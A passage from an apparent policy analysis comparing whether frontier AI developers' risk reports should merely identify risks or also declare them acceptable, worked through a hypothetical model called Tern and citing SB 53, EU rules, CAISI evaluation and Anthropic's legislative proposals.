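Both sides cite the working group whose recommendations led to SB 53. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on "trust but verify" and explicitly takes no position on any particular bill. ARI quotes the report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient". The group supported this with the example of tobacco companies that distorted public understanding of the evidence, and proposed independent verification of companies' claims. A verifier could confirm that 12% of novices succeeded with Tern and that the safeguards stopped 98% of attempts, and the company could still release the model without finding the risk acceptable.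 So the report supports a stronger identification standard than California's, but not necessarily an acceptability standard.

### Candour

Supporters of an identification standard think it produces more honest reports. Under an acceptability standard, everyone who works on Tern's report knows which number would stop the release. If the company decides that the expert who estimated 1 in 200 used an outdated method and drops that estimate, the other four average about 1 in 3,100, and Tern passes easily. The company might be right about the method, but it probably wouldn't have looked as hard for faults in the estimate of 1 in 50,000.

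Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who led the work on the company's new policy welcomed the end of some old requirements because they "were distorting our safety efforts". That person had pushed for the change for about a year, so their judgement carries less weight than an outsider's would.

An identification standard doesn't remove the pressure to understate risk, though. A published estimate of 1 in 200 could bring lawsuits, bad press and questions from a regulator even where the law allows the release. EU law doesn't require online platforms' risk reports to find that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviewers still complain that the reports are vague. How candid a report is probably depends more on who can check it than on whether it includes such a finding.

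The temptation would also be weaker if the company had to choose its experts in advance, commit to a way of combining their estimates and publish all five estimates. If the company excluded the most pessimistic one, readers could see that and quickly recalculate the average with it included.

### Legal exposure and cost

If someone used Tern in an attack, the victims' lawyers could use the company's report as evidence under either standard. Under an acceptability standard, the company would also have declared a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths acceptable. A jury might find that statement monstrous, so companies have a strong reason to avoid making it.

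The sentence may add less legal exposure than it seems to. The test results already prove that the company knew of the danger, and releasing Tern without recording its reasons might make the company look more careless. Choosing a limit in advance, with reasons and outside advice, could help the company show that it took reasonable care.

Exposure to lawsuits can also deter risky releases. If it made the company expect to bear 10% of H instead of 3%, the company's own break-even point would fall from 25% to about 9%, and it would no longer release Tern at 20%. This is a reason not to protect companies from lawsuits in return for a finding of acceptable risk. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with new safety rules.

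Caution certainly takes time and staff. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow its releases. InfoCom reports that Anthropic moved early training of its next advanced model from November to January. It also reports that Anthropic had assigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

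But most of this expense comes from making the models safer, which a careful company might do under either standard. Once Tern's experts have given their estimates, comparing them with a limit takes little time. The finding adds much expense only when the estimates exceed the limit, because the company then has to delay the release or improve its safeguards. If the limit is sensible, the rule is meant to make the company do this.

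A clear procedure can save a company money. CSET expects signatories of the EU's Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The burden on small companies can also be reduced. Anthropic suggests that a developer could cover a broad category of models with one analysis, and that regulators should try to avoid burdening smaller developers.

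### False assurance

A finding of acceptable risk can be wrong, and it may lead people to take fewer precautions. If a regulator endorsed Tern, hospitals might postpone preparing for a biological attack, and the company's staff might stop looking for faults. An identification standard avoids this because the report presents the evidence without calling the model safe.

Even if a report only identifies risks, many customers will assume that the company wouldn't sell the model, or that the government wouldn't allow it, unless someone had judged the risk acceptable. In a sense they are right, because the company accepts the risk on everyone's behalf when it releases the model. An acceptability standard at least makes the company record that decision and its reasons.

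A government review can create the same false impression even if the reviewers make no finding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) must evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The public might easily take "evaluated by the government" to mean "approved by the government", even if CAISI had strongly objected to the model.

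The wording of the finding also matters, because "the risk is acceptable" invites more trust than "three of our five experts put the risk at 1 in 2,000 or lower, one put it slightly higher, and one put it at five times our limit", even though the developer could publish either statement with the same decision to release Tern.

### Designs between the two standards

Legislators could use both standards, requiring a finding of acceptable risk only for models above a capability threshold, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do in their own policies. Amodei's legislative proposal would let the government block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on the computing power used for AI research because the proposal gives companies a direct reason to make their models safer, according to *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного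 регулирования ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian agency ПРАЙМ. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders want thresholds that can be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows.

This spares companies the expense of a full finding for weaker models, but it gives them a reason to keep measured results below the threshold. Suppose a law required the finding for any model that improves novices' success by 12 points. Tern's measured improvement is 7 points, so it would not need the finding, although the true improvement could be as high as 15. The law could instead apply the threshold to the top of the confidence interval. Tern would then need the finding, but if the company tested 400 novices in each group and still measured a 7-point improvement, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 11 points and Tern would be exempt. Companies would therefore have a reason to run larger trials.

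The threshold could also be a level of harm. A confidential draft bill by Anthropic would let the government block only models that threaten over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tern easily meets that level of severity. But such a threshold also needs a minimum probability, because almost any capable model could contribute to a disaster of that size in some far-fetched scenario.

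Another option is a duty of reasonable care without the ban on release that accompanied it in SB 1047. For Tern, 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each would be a loss of $100 billion. If the annual risk is 1 in 2,000, a second filter that halved it would prevent an expected $25 million in losses a year, so a company could refuse to pay $30 million a year for it without breaching the duty. If the risk is 1 in 800, the average estimate, the filter would prevent over $60 million in expected losses a year, and refusing it would be careless.

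A court still has to choose between the estimates, usually after people have died. The duty would work better if the company also had to publish, before release, which precautions it considered, what they cost and why it rejected some of them. Outsiders could then object while the filter was still worth adding.

A developer could also make a reasoned decision that outsiders review. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as well as government testing and a power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. ARI's later blueprint for federal law relies on accredited private verifiers under government supervision, and would let the government go to court to stop a model's development or use. The forum post *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* goes furthest, proposing a full acceptability standard with an outside check.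 It calls for a binding safety standard, an independent audit against it before release, and a regulator that can block any model that fails.

The differences would matter if Tern's reviewer agreed with the most pessimistic expert. If the reviewer could only comment, the company could release Tern the next day, though the public would learn of the objection. If the government had to go to court, it would have to persuade a judge that 1 in 200 was more credible than 1 in 2,000, possibly after Tern was on sale. If Tern had to pass an audit first, the company would have to persuade the auditor that the pessimist was wrong. All three designs could use the same report, but they place the burden of proof on different people.

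Each also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer is late. Under the CAISI proposal, the developer can go ahead if the deadline is missed, so the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute thinks a government team could be faster than a new industry of private assessors, since there are roughly five frontier companies to assess. If a missed deadline blocked the release, the agency's lack of staff would delay the company. The rule B/(B + H) applies here too, so the case for making the company wait is stronger when H is larger compared with B.

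Amodei's proposed waiting period postpones the decision on how to use a model. For 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future models, and the responsible authority could extend the period considerably. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. A waiting period is easy to enforce because it requires no estimate of risk. But if nobody tests the model during that time, the company will know no more about the risk at the end than at the start.
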